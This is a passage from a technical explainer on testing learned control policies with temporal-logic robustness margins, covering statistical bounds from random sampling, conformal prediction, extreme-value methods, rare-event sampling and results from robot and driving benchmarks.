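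Random sampling covers the parameter range evenly, so its violation counts give a rough comparison of the controllers. The learned controller failed more often than the classical one for pole balancing (22% against 9%), the lunar lander (33% against 24%) and cruise control (18% against 0.3%). Zhang and colleagues also observe that classical controllers had larger safe regions on these systems. But for the water tank, the learned controller failed slightly less often (30% against 36%), and its nearest violation was much further away. The comparison uses only one controller of each kind per system, so it is weak evidence about learned controllers in general.

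Across a 20 × 20 grid of deviations, the margin often declined smoothly for classical controllers but changed more abruptly for learned ones. A learned controller with a comfortable margin may therefore be close to a sudden failure, and testers get less warning as their search approaches one.

For fuel control, the search found no violation by either controller in the parameter range. The paper concludes that both are safe throughout that range, which is a stronger claim than the search supports.

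In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues compared the two-layer search with existing falsification tools on six systems with learned controllers. They gave those tools a single score to optimize, which combined the margin with the size of the deviation. Each method had 10,000 simulations per run, which the two-layer search divided into 100 simulations for each of 100 deviations.

They also added a heuristic that compares the worst run found in the changed system with the worst run in the original one. In the car-on-a-track system, two deviations of similar size had almost the same lowest margin, 0.130 and 0.125. Their worst runs had similarity scores of 0.900 and 0.995 with the original system's worst run, where 1 means the two runs, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The heuristic favours the first deviation because it changed the car's behaviour more. The table gives the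 distance to the nearest violation, with the number of violations from three runs in parentheses.

| System | Single score | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 0.300 (90) | 0.285 (69) | 0.256 (79) |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 (74) | 0.020 (84) |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 (11) | 0.102 (22) | 0.068 (57) |
| Car on a track | 0.191 (25) | 0.161 (68) | 0.156 (109) |
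| Cruise control | not supported | 0.110 (43) | 0.138 (110) |
| Water tank | 0.299 (300) | 0.296 (54) | 0.319 (45) |

Under the single score, a larger deviation with a much lower margin can score better than a small deviation that barely violates the specification. The two-layer search found nearer violations in every system where both methods found any, though the difference for the water tank was negligible. The heuristic led to a nearer violation in four of the six systems. Each method had only three runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. In the 2023 experiments, three CMA-ES runs on a four-parameter version of the PID pole balancer found 0, 8 and 48 violations.

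The choice of distance also affects which violation counts as nearest. If the cart in the pole-balancing system becomes heavier and its motor becomes stronger, the two changes can partly cancel out, so the system behaves much as before even though its parameters are far from their original values.

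## What does the lowest margin in a random sample prove?

A falsification search deliberately looks for bad runs, so its results don't show how often a policy fails in normal use. In random testing, the tester draws starting states, actions and disturbances from the distribution expected in use, simulates N independent runs and records their lowest margin, m. Like any observed margin, m is an upper bound on the worst-case margin. The tester can also conclude, with high confidence, that all but a small fraction of unsimulated runs from the same distribution would score at least m.

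### The basic bound

Choose a small fraction ε, and let q be the margin that cuts off the lowest ε of all runs. If at least one test run lands in this lowest fraction, m is no higher than q, and a new run scores below m with probability at most ε. The statement can fail only if all N test runs miss the lowest fraction. Each run misses it with probability 1 − ε, so N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. This gives

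P(new run scores at least m) ≥ 1 − ε, with confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

If many runs share the same margin, there may be no value that exactly a fraction ε of runs score at or below. In that case, let q be the lowest value such that at least a fraction ε of runs score q or less. At most a fraction ε then score strictly below q, and the argument still works.

The fraction ε applies to a future run, while the confidence applies to the test sample, which may by chance contain no low runs. The tester needs at least ln β / ln(1 − ε) runs to keep the probability of such a sample at or below β.

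| Fraction ε | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for a one-in-a-million chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 13.8 million |

Raising the confidence takes few extra runs, because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. Making ε ten times smaller takes about ten times as many runs. N does not depend on the size of the neural network, the number of state variables or the length of the formula.

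Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, state the bound for the highest cost in a sample, which is equivalent when the cost is −ρ. They derive it from scenario optimisation, which replaces a constraint that must hold for every uncertain outcome with constraints for only the sampled outcomes. They also use it to bound the mean. If no run can score below L, the mean margin is at least (1 − ε)m + εL with the same confidence. For the cart, L is −2.5, so if the lowest margin in 299 runs is 0.5, the mean margin is at least 0.47 with 95% confidence.

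### A quantile, not the minimum

The bound does not limit how low the margin can be in the remaining fraction of runs. For the cart policy that hits the wall in 1% of runs, a sample of 100 runs contains no collision with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the sample minimum is 0.5, although the worst-case margin is −0.5.

The bound is still correct here. With 100 sampled runs and 95% confidence, it allows up to 3% of all the policy's runs to score below 0.5, and 1% do. Because some runs score lower, 0.5 is not the policy's worst-case margin.

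A sample of 299 runs has a 5% chance of missing this failure, and a sample of 1,000 has a 0.004% chance. But if the failure occurred in only one run in a million, on average, 1,000 runs would almost always miss it. For any sample size, there is a policy that passes nearly every such test and still has an arbitrarily low worst-case margin.

### A learned agent on an evasion task

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski and colleagues) uses the bound to test a robot controller before and after learning. The robot must drive to a goal while an obstacle moves nearby. If the obstacle is ahead and the two are on course to come within 0.4 metres of each other in the next second, the robot must turn to a prescribed side. It may stop turning once it faces at right angles to the direct route.

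The method has three steps:

1. Test a hand-written safe controller while adding random changes to its commands. The changes were at most 0.002 metres per second in speed and 0.01 radians per second in turning rate. Each run had a random starting state.
2. Train an agent to choose the changes itself, within the same limits. Its reward was the extra progress towards the goal compared with the safe controller.
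3. Test the learned agent.

The last step is necessary because the first test covers random changes, not the ones the agent chooses. By the end of training, the agent mostly chose changes near the limits, and random changes rarely stay near the limits for a whole run.

Each test used 50 runs. With ε set to 5%, the confidence is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. The lowest score was 0.276 for the safe controller, both with and without random changes, and 0.221 for the learned agent. All three scores are positive, so for each controller we can be 92.3% confident that at most 5% of runs violate the specification. Lowering that bound to 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 2,560 runs.

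A run that breaks the rule scores −1. Any other run gets a performance score based on how much closer it came to the goal and how much of the time limit it left unused. The 0.221 therefore shows that none of the 50 runs broke the rule, but it doesn't measure how close any of them came to breaking it.

In a larger sample of 200 runs each, the learned agent averaged 0.78 and the safe controller 0.76. This difference is smaller than its sampling error of about 0.03, so the improvement may be due to chance.

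Krasowski and colleagues also ran both controllers on physical robots in the Robotarium, a testbed that researchers can use remotely. One run of the learned agent scored 0.114 and one run of the safe controller scored 0.089, both below the minimums from the tests. These scores are consistent with the bound, which allows up to 5% of runs to score lower and covers only the simulated system.

### Carrying a bound to a new policy

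A sample-based bound applies to one policy, so each update normally requires a new test. Cloete and colleagues instead certify a base policy once and limit how far later policies can depart from it.

Their certificate for the base policy allows for violations in the sample. If k of N runs violate the specification, the bound ε on the violation probability is the solution of

β = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

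where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The right-hand side is the chance that a policy with violation probability ε produces k or fewer violations. With k = 0, it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. A single violation in 299 runs raises the bound at 95% confidence from 1% to 1.6%.

In the experiment, a simulated robot had 21 steps to reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave a bound of 0.9%, with a one-in-ten-million chance of error. A sample of that size with no violations would have given a bound of 0.16%, so the base policy must have failed in some of the runs.

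The bound for the new policy is ε·αᵀ, as introduced earlier, where α is the largest factor by which any action's probability can increase and T is the number of steps. It holds because a run's probability is a product with one action probability per step, and a new policy changes only those factors. The same argument applies to runs with a margin below m, so the sample-minimum bound also carries over to the new policy.

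A program enforces the limit at every step by replacing the new policy's Gaussian action distribution with the closest one whose density never exceeds α times the base policy's. The result must be narrower than the base distribution, because the tails of a wider Gaussian would eventually exceed any multiple of the base density. The base policy therefore has to be fairly random to leave room for improvement.

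The limit also means that the new policy can't take any action that the base policy excludes, so its worst-case margin can't be lower than the base policy's. This doesn't help with Gaussian policies, since the base policy can already take every action.

Cloete and colleagues trained a faster policy with the limit in place and tested it for 1,000 episodes at each value of α.

| α | Violation bound carried over from the base policy | Violation bound from testing the new policy | Mean steps to the goal |
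|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.9% | about 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 10% | about 2.5% | 13.7 |
| 1.25 | 100% | about 2.5% | – |
| 100 | 100% | about 2.5% | 12.0 |

The carried-over bound is useless by α = 1.25, although the tests show no increase in violations even at α = 100. At α = 1, the two bounds describe the same policy, and the test-based one is higher mainly because it uses 1,000 runs instead of 10,000. But the carried-over bound is available before the new policy runs, which matters if training takes place on a real machine. At α = 1.12, the trip is only 2% shorter, while the violation bound is 11 times as large.

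The bound is loose because it assumes that every action in every violating run has become α times as likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a policy that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely. The error compounds with each step, which is why the experiment used a tenth of the usual number of decisions per second.

How the new policy learns also matters. A second policy trained without regard to the hazard, and the limit was applied only afterwards. It reached the goal in 11.3 steps at α = 100, but its violation rate was much higher and its average path crossed the hazard.

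### Bounds from ranks

Ranking the runs gives another guarantee for the sample minimum. If N test runs and one new run come independently from the same distribution, each of the N + 1 runs is equally likely to be the lowest. The new run therefore scores below m with probability at most 1/(N + 1). More generally, it scores below the r-th lowest test run with probability at most r/(N + 1). This argument is the basis of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that attach guarantees to predictions without assuming a particular distribution.

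With 99 runs, the rank bound is 1%. The basic bound needed 299 runs to reach 1% at 95% confidence, because it is a stronger guarantee. The rank bound is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn. If margins are continuous, more than 1% of future runs fall below the minimum in 37% of 99-run samples. The average is still 1% because the percentage is lower in the other samples. The basic bound limits the share of samples in which the percentage exceeds 1% to 5%.

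O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, connect the two guarantees. In terms of margins, suppose the tester discards the r lowest runs and takes the lowest remaining margin as a threshold. Let V be the probability that a new run falls below this threshold. Then

P(V ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

E[V] ≤ (r + 1)/(N + 1)

With r = 0, the first line is the basic bound and the second is the rank bound. Discarding runs gives a higher threshold but requires a larger sample. For ε = 1% at 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 runs to use the lowest margin and 473 to use the second lowest. A follow-up, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends this interpretation to controller-design methods that discard samples, treating the discarded samples as permitted exceptions.

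Conformal prediction can also bound the margin of a run that is still in progress. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) starts with a program that forecasts the rest of the run, which gives a predicted margin. On each of N calibration runs, the method records the predicted margin minus the true one, so a positive difference means that the forecast was too optimistic. It then sorts the differences and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call this value C. For a new run,

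P(true margin ≥ predicted margin − C) ≥ 1 − δ

With 99 calibration runs and δ = 5%, C is the 95th smallest difference. If C is 0.2 and the predicted margin is 0.5, the lower bound is 0.3. The 95% coverage is an average over all runs and calibration samples, so it may not hold among runs with this forecast. If the forecast is the same for every run, the method reduces to the rank bound on the margins themselves.

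*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies the idea to the trajectory instead. It builds a region around the predicted trajectory that should contain the true one with probability 1 − δ, then computes the lowest margin of any trajectory in the region. A negative value triggers a safety override. This minimum covers only likely trajectories, so it can still be higher than the worst-case margin.

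### Getting closer to the true minimum

To bound the minimum rather than a quantile, the tester needs an assumption about the runs the sample missed. One option is the Lipschitz bound from the grid method, with random starts in place of the grid. If each test run has probability at least p of starting within distance η of the worst start, the true minimum is at least m − Lη with confidence 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where L is now the margin's Lipschitz constant.

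The cart that moves 40% of its remaining distance has L = 0.6. If its starting positions are drawn uniformly between 4.9 and 5.1 metres, at least 5% of them lie within 0.01 metres of the worst one, wherever it is. After 100 runs, the worst-case margin is therefore at least m − 0.006 with 99.4% confidence. Like the grid, this approach becomes impractical when there are many starting variables.

*Extreme-value theory* uses the shape of the distribution's tail instead. The tester divides the costs −ρ into blocks of equal size and keeps the highest cost in each block. As the blocks grow, the block maxima of many common distributions approach a known family of distributions with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) explains that a finite highest value exists only if ξ is negative. That value is μ − σ/ξ, and its negative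 estimates the worst-case margin.

The method works when margins thin out regularly towards the worst case. The cart that moves 40% of its remaining distance has margins spread evenly between 0.135 and 0.161, so the lowest few values in a sample show roughly where the distribution ends. For the cart that hits the wall in 1% of runs, a sample without a collision contains only the value 0.5, and no curve fitted to that sample could predict the collision margin of −0.5.

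Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, use extreme-value theory to certify that a system is stable. They work with a Lyapunov function, which resembles a measure of energy. If it decreases everywhere in a suitable region except at the resting point, the system settles down from any start in that region. They therefore need the function's highest rate of change over the region. This is the same kind of problem as finding the worst-case margin of an invariant, with the sign reversed.

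Their program runs many random searches for high values, keeps the highest result in each block and fits the extreme-value distribution to these maxima. It then repeats the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence bound on the distribution's endpoint. It accepts the region if this bound is negative and the data pass a goodness-of-fit test.

Zanotta and colleagues prove that ξ = −p/d, where d is the number of state variables and p describes how sharply the function falls away from its peak (2 for an ordinary smooth peak). The proof assumes that the searches have settled into their long-run distribution and that the peak is an isolated point, not a plateau. In practice, it is usually impossible to confirm that the searches have settled, and passing the goodness-of-fit test doesn't prove it, so Zanotta and colleagues call the result a conditional certificate.

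On a two-variable benchmark, an exact method certified 95% of the true stable region. The extreme-value method certified 83% with the same Lyapunov function and 37% with a simpler one. It also accepted a 500-variable system within ten minutes, while the exact methods handled at most 20 variables. The 500-variable system was linear, so its stability could have been determined directly from the eigenvalues of its matrix. The test shows that the procedure can run at this size, but not that it gives correct answers for difficult systems.

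The formula for ξ also suggests that, in high dimensions, a tiny error in estimating ξ could change whether the system passes. With 500 variables and a smooth peak, ξ is −0.004 and the endpoint lies 250σ above μ. If the fit gave −0.005 instead, with the same μ and σ, the endpoint would lie 200σ above μ.

Learned policies can also break the assumptions of extreme-value theory, because discrete actions and whole-number signals often produce plateaus, where many runs share the same margin. A less ambitious use of the theory is to predict how often a given level will occur. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes work that fits extreme-value distributions to near-misses in ordinary driving data to predict the probability of collisions.

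### Sampling rare failures

Ordinary sampling needs about 3 million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures occur in at most one run in a million. Two techniques reduce the number of runs needed by producing failures more often and correcting the estimate for the higher failure rate.

*Importance sampling* changes the probabilities during testing and weights each result to compensate. Suppose the tester makes the cart take its dangerous move at x = 2 in 50% of runs instead of 1%. Each collision then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a collision. About 50 collisions in 100 runs give an estimated collision probability of 50 × 0.02/100, or 1%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 9,900 ordinary runs.

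The tester has to know roughly where failures occur, and a badly chosen sampling distribution can make the estimate less precise than one from ordinary sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore combines importance sampling with a search for dangerous regions that ordinary runs seldom reach. It uses the results to certify failure probabilities for proposed sets of safe starting states.

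*Multilevel splitting* estimates the failure probability in stages defined by the margin. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) uses a series of falling margin levels that ends at zero. About half of all runs fall below the first level, about half of those fall below the second, and so on. The failure probability is the product of these fractions, so ten levels correspond to a probability of about one in a thousand, and twenty to about one in a million.

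The difficult part is drawing new runs that are below the current level. For Gaussian noise with mean zero, the sampler takes the noise w₀ from a run already below the level, draws fresh noise w₁ and combines them as w₀ cos θ + w₁ sin θ. It looks for an angle θ at which the new run is also below the level.

Scher and colleagues prove a bound on the error for linear systems. With ten levels and 250 samples per level, there is at most a 0.25% chance that the estimate is more than twice the true failure probability. The bound covers only overestimates, although underestimates are more dangerous because they make the policy look safer than it is. It also assumes that the samples are nearly independent and that no level is much harder to reach than planned.

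For black-box systems, the method requires a known noise distribution that doesn't depend on the state, and a margin that changes at a limited rate with the noise. A Gaussian policy can meet these conditions if the simulator draws standard normal noise, then scales and shifts it according to the state. A policy with discrete actions usually can't, because a tiny change in the noise can switch the action and make the margin jump.

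Newer tools make splitting faster. *SENTIL* (2026) runs it on a graphics processor. For a collision-avoidance problem with a failure probability of one in ten million, splitting took 8.3 seconds, compared with 4,200 seconds for ordinary sampling on a conventional processor. The two runs differ in both method and hardware, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from splitting.

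Both techniques can estimate the probability that the margin falls below zero or any lower threshold. They can show, for example, that margins below −1 are extremely rare, but not that they are impossible.

### When the guarantee lapses

The basic bound requires independent runs. Suppose that each time a cart is switched on, it is randomly set either to stand still or to drive at full speed into the wall, with a 1% chance of the wall. If the tester performs 299 runs without switching it off, every run has the same setting, so the chance of missing the failure is 99% instead of the 5% it would be with independent runs. Overlapping sections of one long run, or many runs in the same random weather, cause a milder version of this problem. Runs from a falsification search aren't independent either, since each depends on the results of earlier ones.

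The guarantee also fails if the tester uses the same runs to choose the policy. Suppose a developer trains 100 policies that each fail in slightly more than 1% of runs, and tests each one 299 times. About five will pass without a failure by luck, and the developer will pick one of those. Restarting the test after every failure also invalidates the guarantee, because almost any policy eventually produces 299 clean runs in a row.

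The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy on fresh runs. The developer can also divide the permitted error among the candidates. With 100 candidates, a total error of 5% leaves 0.05% for each, so each policy needs 757 runs instead of 299. This problem arose in the first step of the evasion study, where an algorithm enlarged the range of permitted changes until a test failed and kept the largest range that had passed. A fresh test of the learned agent avoids this problem.

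Finally, the test runs must come from the same distribution as the runs in use. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) tested conformal bounds when they don't. In each of 50 trials, it calibrated the bounds on 2,000 runs from one distribution and checked them on 100 runs from another, aiming for bounds that hold for 80% of runs. The standard method fell short of 80%, while a version that lowers the bound to allow for the change reached it. That version requires a limit on how much the two distributions differ, which the tester has to assume or estimate.

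The ratio argument of Cloete and colleagues gives a similar correction for the basic bound. If no starting state is more than twice as likely in use as in testing, and nothing else changes, ε at most doubles. But the argument doesn't apply to starting states that the tests leave out entirely. For example, a million runs of the careful cart from x = 5 would not reveal that it collides from x = 4.

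## What have margin-based evaluations of learned policies found?

Most papers on robot learning judge a policy by its success rate, the share of runs that complete the task. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) proposed reporting STL margins alongside success rates. It plotted the margin of every run for six policies that push a bowl across a table with a real robot arm. The specification required the arm's tip to stay above a set height whenever a contact sensor read more than 100.

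Without contact, the sensor read about 20, so those runs had margins near 80. In runs with contact, the margin was a difference in height and was close to 0. The two groups of margins are in different units, so the gap between them has no physical meaning. The policy with the most margins near 80 was the one that most often failed to touch the bowl, so it scored well by not doing the task, like the cart that never moves.

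In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) describe a tool that makes such measurements easier. It computes margins at every step of a run and connects to nine simulators and benchmarks. They point out that a success rate depends partly on a threshold, such as how close an object must be to its target, so a benchmark that changes the threshold can reverse the ranking of two policies.

### Robots that succeed unsafely

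Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored 24 such policies on two existing simulated benchmarks. They scored 18 on the tabletop tasks of LIBERO and nine on the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365. Some policies were scored on both, which makes 27 entries. Each LIBERO entry has 800 runs, and each RoboCasa-365 entry has 900.

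The safety requirements are eight invariants of the form "always, this quantity is within its limit". The last column is explained below.

| Quantity | Limit | Depth reaches 1 at |
|---|---|---|
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Largest force in any contact | 200 N | 400 N |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm | 10 mm |
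| Tilt of a held object while the robot carries it | 15° | 30° |
| Downward slip of a gripped object | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| Largest joint torque | 87 N·m | 174 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | none | any contact |

Each task uses only the clauses that make sense for it. For example, sliding a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it by about 60°, so Fan and colleagues drop the tilt clause for that task. They join the remaining clauses in a single conjunction and count a run as unsafe if its margin is negative.

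The size of that margin is hard to use because the clauses have different units. Fan and colleagues therefore convert each clause's margin ρ into a depth between 0 and 1:

depth = min( 1, max(0, −ρ) / Δ )

Here Δ is the difference between the two numbers in the clause's row of the table. A run with a 300 N contact and a 6 mm displacement has depths of 0.5 and 0.2, and its score is the larger, 0.5. The Violation Severity Index (VSI) is the mean score over all runs, with safe runs counting as 0.

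The VSI takes the worst moment within each run and then averages across runs, so it isn't a worst-case margin. It also gives all violations of depth 1 or more the same score, so a 400 N impact scores the same as a 4,000 N impact.

The table shows six of the 27 entries. The last column is the VSI divided by the share of unsafe runs, which gives the mean depth of the unsafe ones.

| Benchmark and policy | Success | Safe runs | Successful but unsafe | VSI | Mean depth when unsafe |
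|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 0.104 | 0.58 |
| LIBERO: GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 0.169 | 0.60 |
| LIBERO: OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 0.174 | 0.77 |
| RoboCasa-365: π₀ | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| RoboCasa-365: π₀.₅ | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| RoboCasa-365: Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 0.233 | 0.47 |

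Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, yet 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, each policy broke a safety clause in 38–56% of its successful runs. The policy with the highest success rate was also the safest in only two of the five task suites (four from LIBERO, plus RoboCasa-365).

All 27 entries had unsafe runs, so every policy has a negative worst-case margin in these simulators. A test that requires a nonnegative worst-case margin would reject them all, and only the rates and severity scores show which policies are better.

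The severity scores need careful interpretation because any run in which the arm touches itself automatically scores 1, regardless of how hard the contact was. Such runs made up about 7% of OpenVLA-7B's total and contributed 0.071 of its VSI of 0.174.

Fan and colleagues also checked whether policies looked safe because they did nothing. In 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task suite, the robot touched something in every run that was safe but failed the task. In the other 11, the robot touched nothing in at most 7.2% of such runs. The bowl-pushing problem therefore has little effect here.

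### How much the limits matter

The share of safe runs changes a lot with the force limit. Averaged over policies, it is 61% on LIBERO and 26% on RoboCasa-365 with a limit of 100 N, 78% and 49% with 200 N, and 87% and 77% with 500 N. Fan and colleagues use 200 N as a stand-in for a household limit, and took it from a standard for robots that work next to people.

They conclude that rankings are largely stable under moderate changes to the limits. This holds better for the overall order than for first place. In all five suites, raising the force limit to 500 N changed which policy had the highest safety rate, counting a new tie for first place as a change.

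The torque clause never failed, but this is weak evidence that the joints are safe, because the benchmark applies an 87 N·m limit to the whole arm and the limit for the wrist joints is 12 N·m. Mensah and Kress-Gazit use the 12 N·m limit for the wrist in their LIBERO example.

Most force violations were short. On LIBERO, the longest stretch above the limit in a violating run typically lasted one control step, or 0.05 seconds. The margin can therefore depend on how the simulator handles a single impact. Fan and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting only force violations that lasted at least two steps. This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. The fifteen high-scoring policies were still unsafe in 10–22% of runs, as were 26–46% of successful RoboCasa-365 runs.

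Some of the violations may be unavoidable given the tasks. On one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy violated a clause. Either the task can't be done within the limits or none of these policies has learned how, and the data are consistent with both.

Safety labels can also improve a policy that already succeeds almost every time. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π₀.₅, each with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting state, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Success labels could not have distinguished the two runs in a pair, because both succeeded. Over three training runs, the average share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% and the VSI fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

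### Three statistics for a black-box policy

Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, imagine a regulator who can watch a robot's runs but can't inspect its software. The regulator writes STL rules, computes the margins ρ₁, …, ρ_N of N runs for each rule and reports three numbers to the designer, who retrains the policy:

- The Total Robustness Value (TRV) is the sum ρ₁ + … + ρ_N.
- The Largest Robustness Value (LRV) is, despite its name, the lowest margin, min(ρ₁, …, ρ_N).
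- The Average Violation Robustness Value (AVRV) is the mean of the negative margins only.

The formula for TRV is a sum, but Sakano and colleagues describe it as average performance, and their reported values are consistent with a mean. LRV is the sample minimum.

If LRV is far below AVRV, the regulator flags rare but severe failures. Suppose ten runs violate a rule, nine with margin −1 and one with −19. AVRV, the mean of these margins, is −2.8, and LRV, the lowest, is −19. If all ten runs had margin −19, both values would be −19 and the problem would be systematic. Sakano and colleagues don't say how large the gap must be.

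One evaluation tested a policy that drives in the video game *Super Mario Kart*, with 100 runs before retraining and 100 after. The retraining added stronger penalties for speeding and leaving the track.

| Rule | Runs that satisfied it | TRV (as a mean) | LRV | AVRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −0.13 → 10.08 | −12 → −10 | −11.45 → −5.25 |
| After leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −17.4 → 0.8 | −19 → −19 | −19 → −19 |
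| After starting a sharp turn, don't accelerate until it levels out | 87% → 95% | −0.06 → 0.55 | −2.14 → −2.14 | −1.56 → −2.13 |

For the speed rule, the worst violation before retraining was barely larger than the average one. After retraining, 17 runs still broke the limit, and the worst of them exceeded it by almost twice the average.

AVRV can get worse while a policy improves. Retraining reduced violations of the turning rule from 13 to 5, but the remaining violations were more severe on average, so a designer who looked only at AVRV would think retraining had done harm.

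Sakano and colleagues also retrained a small wheeled robot with three rules of its own. They report that satisfaction rose by an average of 43.8 percentage points across all six rules. That average appears to include a gain of 53 points for the robot's rule against sharp turns, but the reported rates for that rule, 9% and 36%, differ by 27 points, which would make the average 39.5. The lowest margin improved for only three of the six rules.

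### What the 99% leaves out

The track rule has the most impressive success rate in the table. Its AVRV equals its LRV, so every violating run had the same margin, −19. If satisfying runs have margin 1, the mean is 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × (−19) = −17.4 before retraining and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−19) = 0.8 afterwards. Both match the reported values.

Retraining raised the success rate from very poor to nearly perfect, but the one remaining failure shows that the policy can still leave the track and not return in time. Its worst-case margin is therefore at most −19, the same upper bound as before.

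The −19 is a poor measure of severity because the predicate depends only on the type of surface the car is on. A car that returns one step late gets the same margin as one that never returns, so for this rule the margin works as a pass/fail label.

The test for rare, severe failures also misses this case. With a single violation, the average and worst violations are equal, so the gap between them is zero. The test can detect a severe failure only when milder ones also occur.

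By the binomial bound from the previous section, one failure in 100 independent runs is also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 4.7%, at 95% confidence. Some failures that did not occur in these runs might have a margin below −19 if the predicate measured distance from the track.

All 100 runs took place on one track with fixed conditions, so the differences between them came from the policy's random choices. The runs don't show what happens on another track or with other cars in the way. Sakano and colleagues say their method doesn't address coverage or rare events.

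### A throttle controller for an F-16

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* reports a satisfaction rate and a mean margin, but not the minimum margin. Beirami and Islam trained a policy to hold a simulated F-16 at a target airspeed by controlling its throttle. The simulation tracks only the airspeed and the engine's response, and keeps the aircraft in level flight. In the basic version of the task, the airspeed must stay within 5% of the target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run.

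The study compares three controllers. The first applies the learned policy directly. The second, which the paper calls a rule-based STL shield, limits how fast the throttle can change but, as described, never evaluates an STL formula. The third, a conformal shield, predicts the airspeed six steps ahead, allows for prediction error, and chooses a throttle setting that keeps the lowest predicted margin positive if possible.

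Each controller flew 20 runs at four levels of difficulty. The harder levels add noise, delays and throttle limits, and also tighten the specification.

| Level (allowed error) | Policy alone | Rate limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (5%) | 100%, 0.044 | 100%, 0.044 | 100%, 0.044 |
| Mild (4%) | 100%, 0.030 | 100%, 0.032 | 100%, 0.032 |
| Moderate (3%) | 90%, 0.016 | 95%, 0.021 | 100%, 0.020 |
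| Strong (2%) | 60%, 0.006 | 75%, 0.017 | 95%, 0.017 |

Each entry gives the share of runs that satisfied the specification, then the mean margin. At the hardest level, the conformal shield failed once, the rate limit five times and the policy alone eight times. The shield's improvement over the policy alone is unlikely to be chance. Its advantage over the rate limit is less certain, since two equally good controllers would differ by at least that much in about 18% of such comparisons.

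The paper explains the equal means of 0.017 by noting that two controllers can have similar averages but different numbers of violations. That is true in general but can't explain these numbers. At the hardest level, a margin can't exceed the allowed error of 0.02, so if five of 20 runs have negative margins, the mean must be below 0.015. The reported 0.017 is possible only if the calculation leaves out some runs or uses a different margin. Publishing the 20 margins, or at least the lowest one, would have made this easy to check.

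The result also isn't a 95% guarantee, because the shield's error allowance covers 70% of one-step prediction errors under nominal conditions, and the hardest tests use different conditions. The shield also slowed settling after a change of target speed, from 2.3 seconds for the policy alone to 6.3 seconds.

### Agents that write text and use tools

Margins are harder to apply to language-model agents, which act by writing text and calling software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents, and describes STL margins as natural for robots and other physical systems. Thirteen of the studies use some form of temporal logic, but typical requirements, such as "never access data without authentication", have yes-or-no parts.

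One can express such a requirement numerically by assigning 1 to authenticated and 0 to not authenticated, with a threshold of 0.5. Every run then has a margin of 0.5 or −0.5, which adds no information to the verdict. Fan and colleagues treat contact between parts of the robot's arm this way.

Some requirements for agents have useful numerical margins. If an agent may spend at most $100 and spends $80, its margin is $20. Requirements about meaning, such as "don't reveal confidential information" or "don't give dangerous advice", are harder to measure. A margin that guarantees a tolerance needs a distance to the nearest violation, and no accepted distance between texts is suitable. The size of an edit is a poor guide to the change in meaning, because adding "not" can reverse an instruction and rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning unchanged.

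A classifier could supply a score, such as the estimated probability that a message reveals a secret. The margin would then measure the classifier's confidence, so a misclassified harmful message could have a large positive margin.

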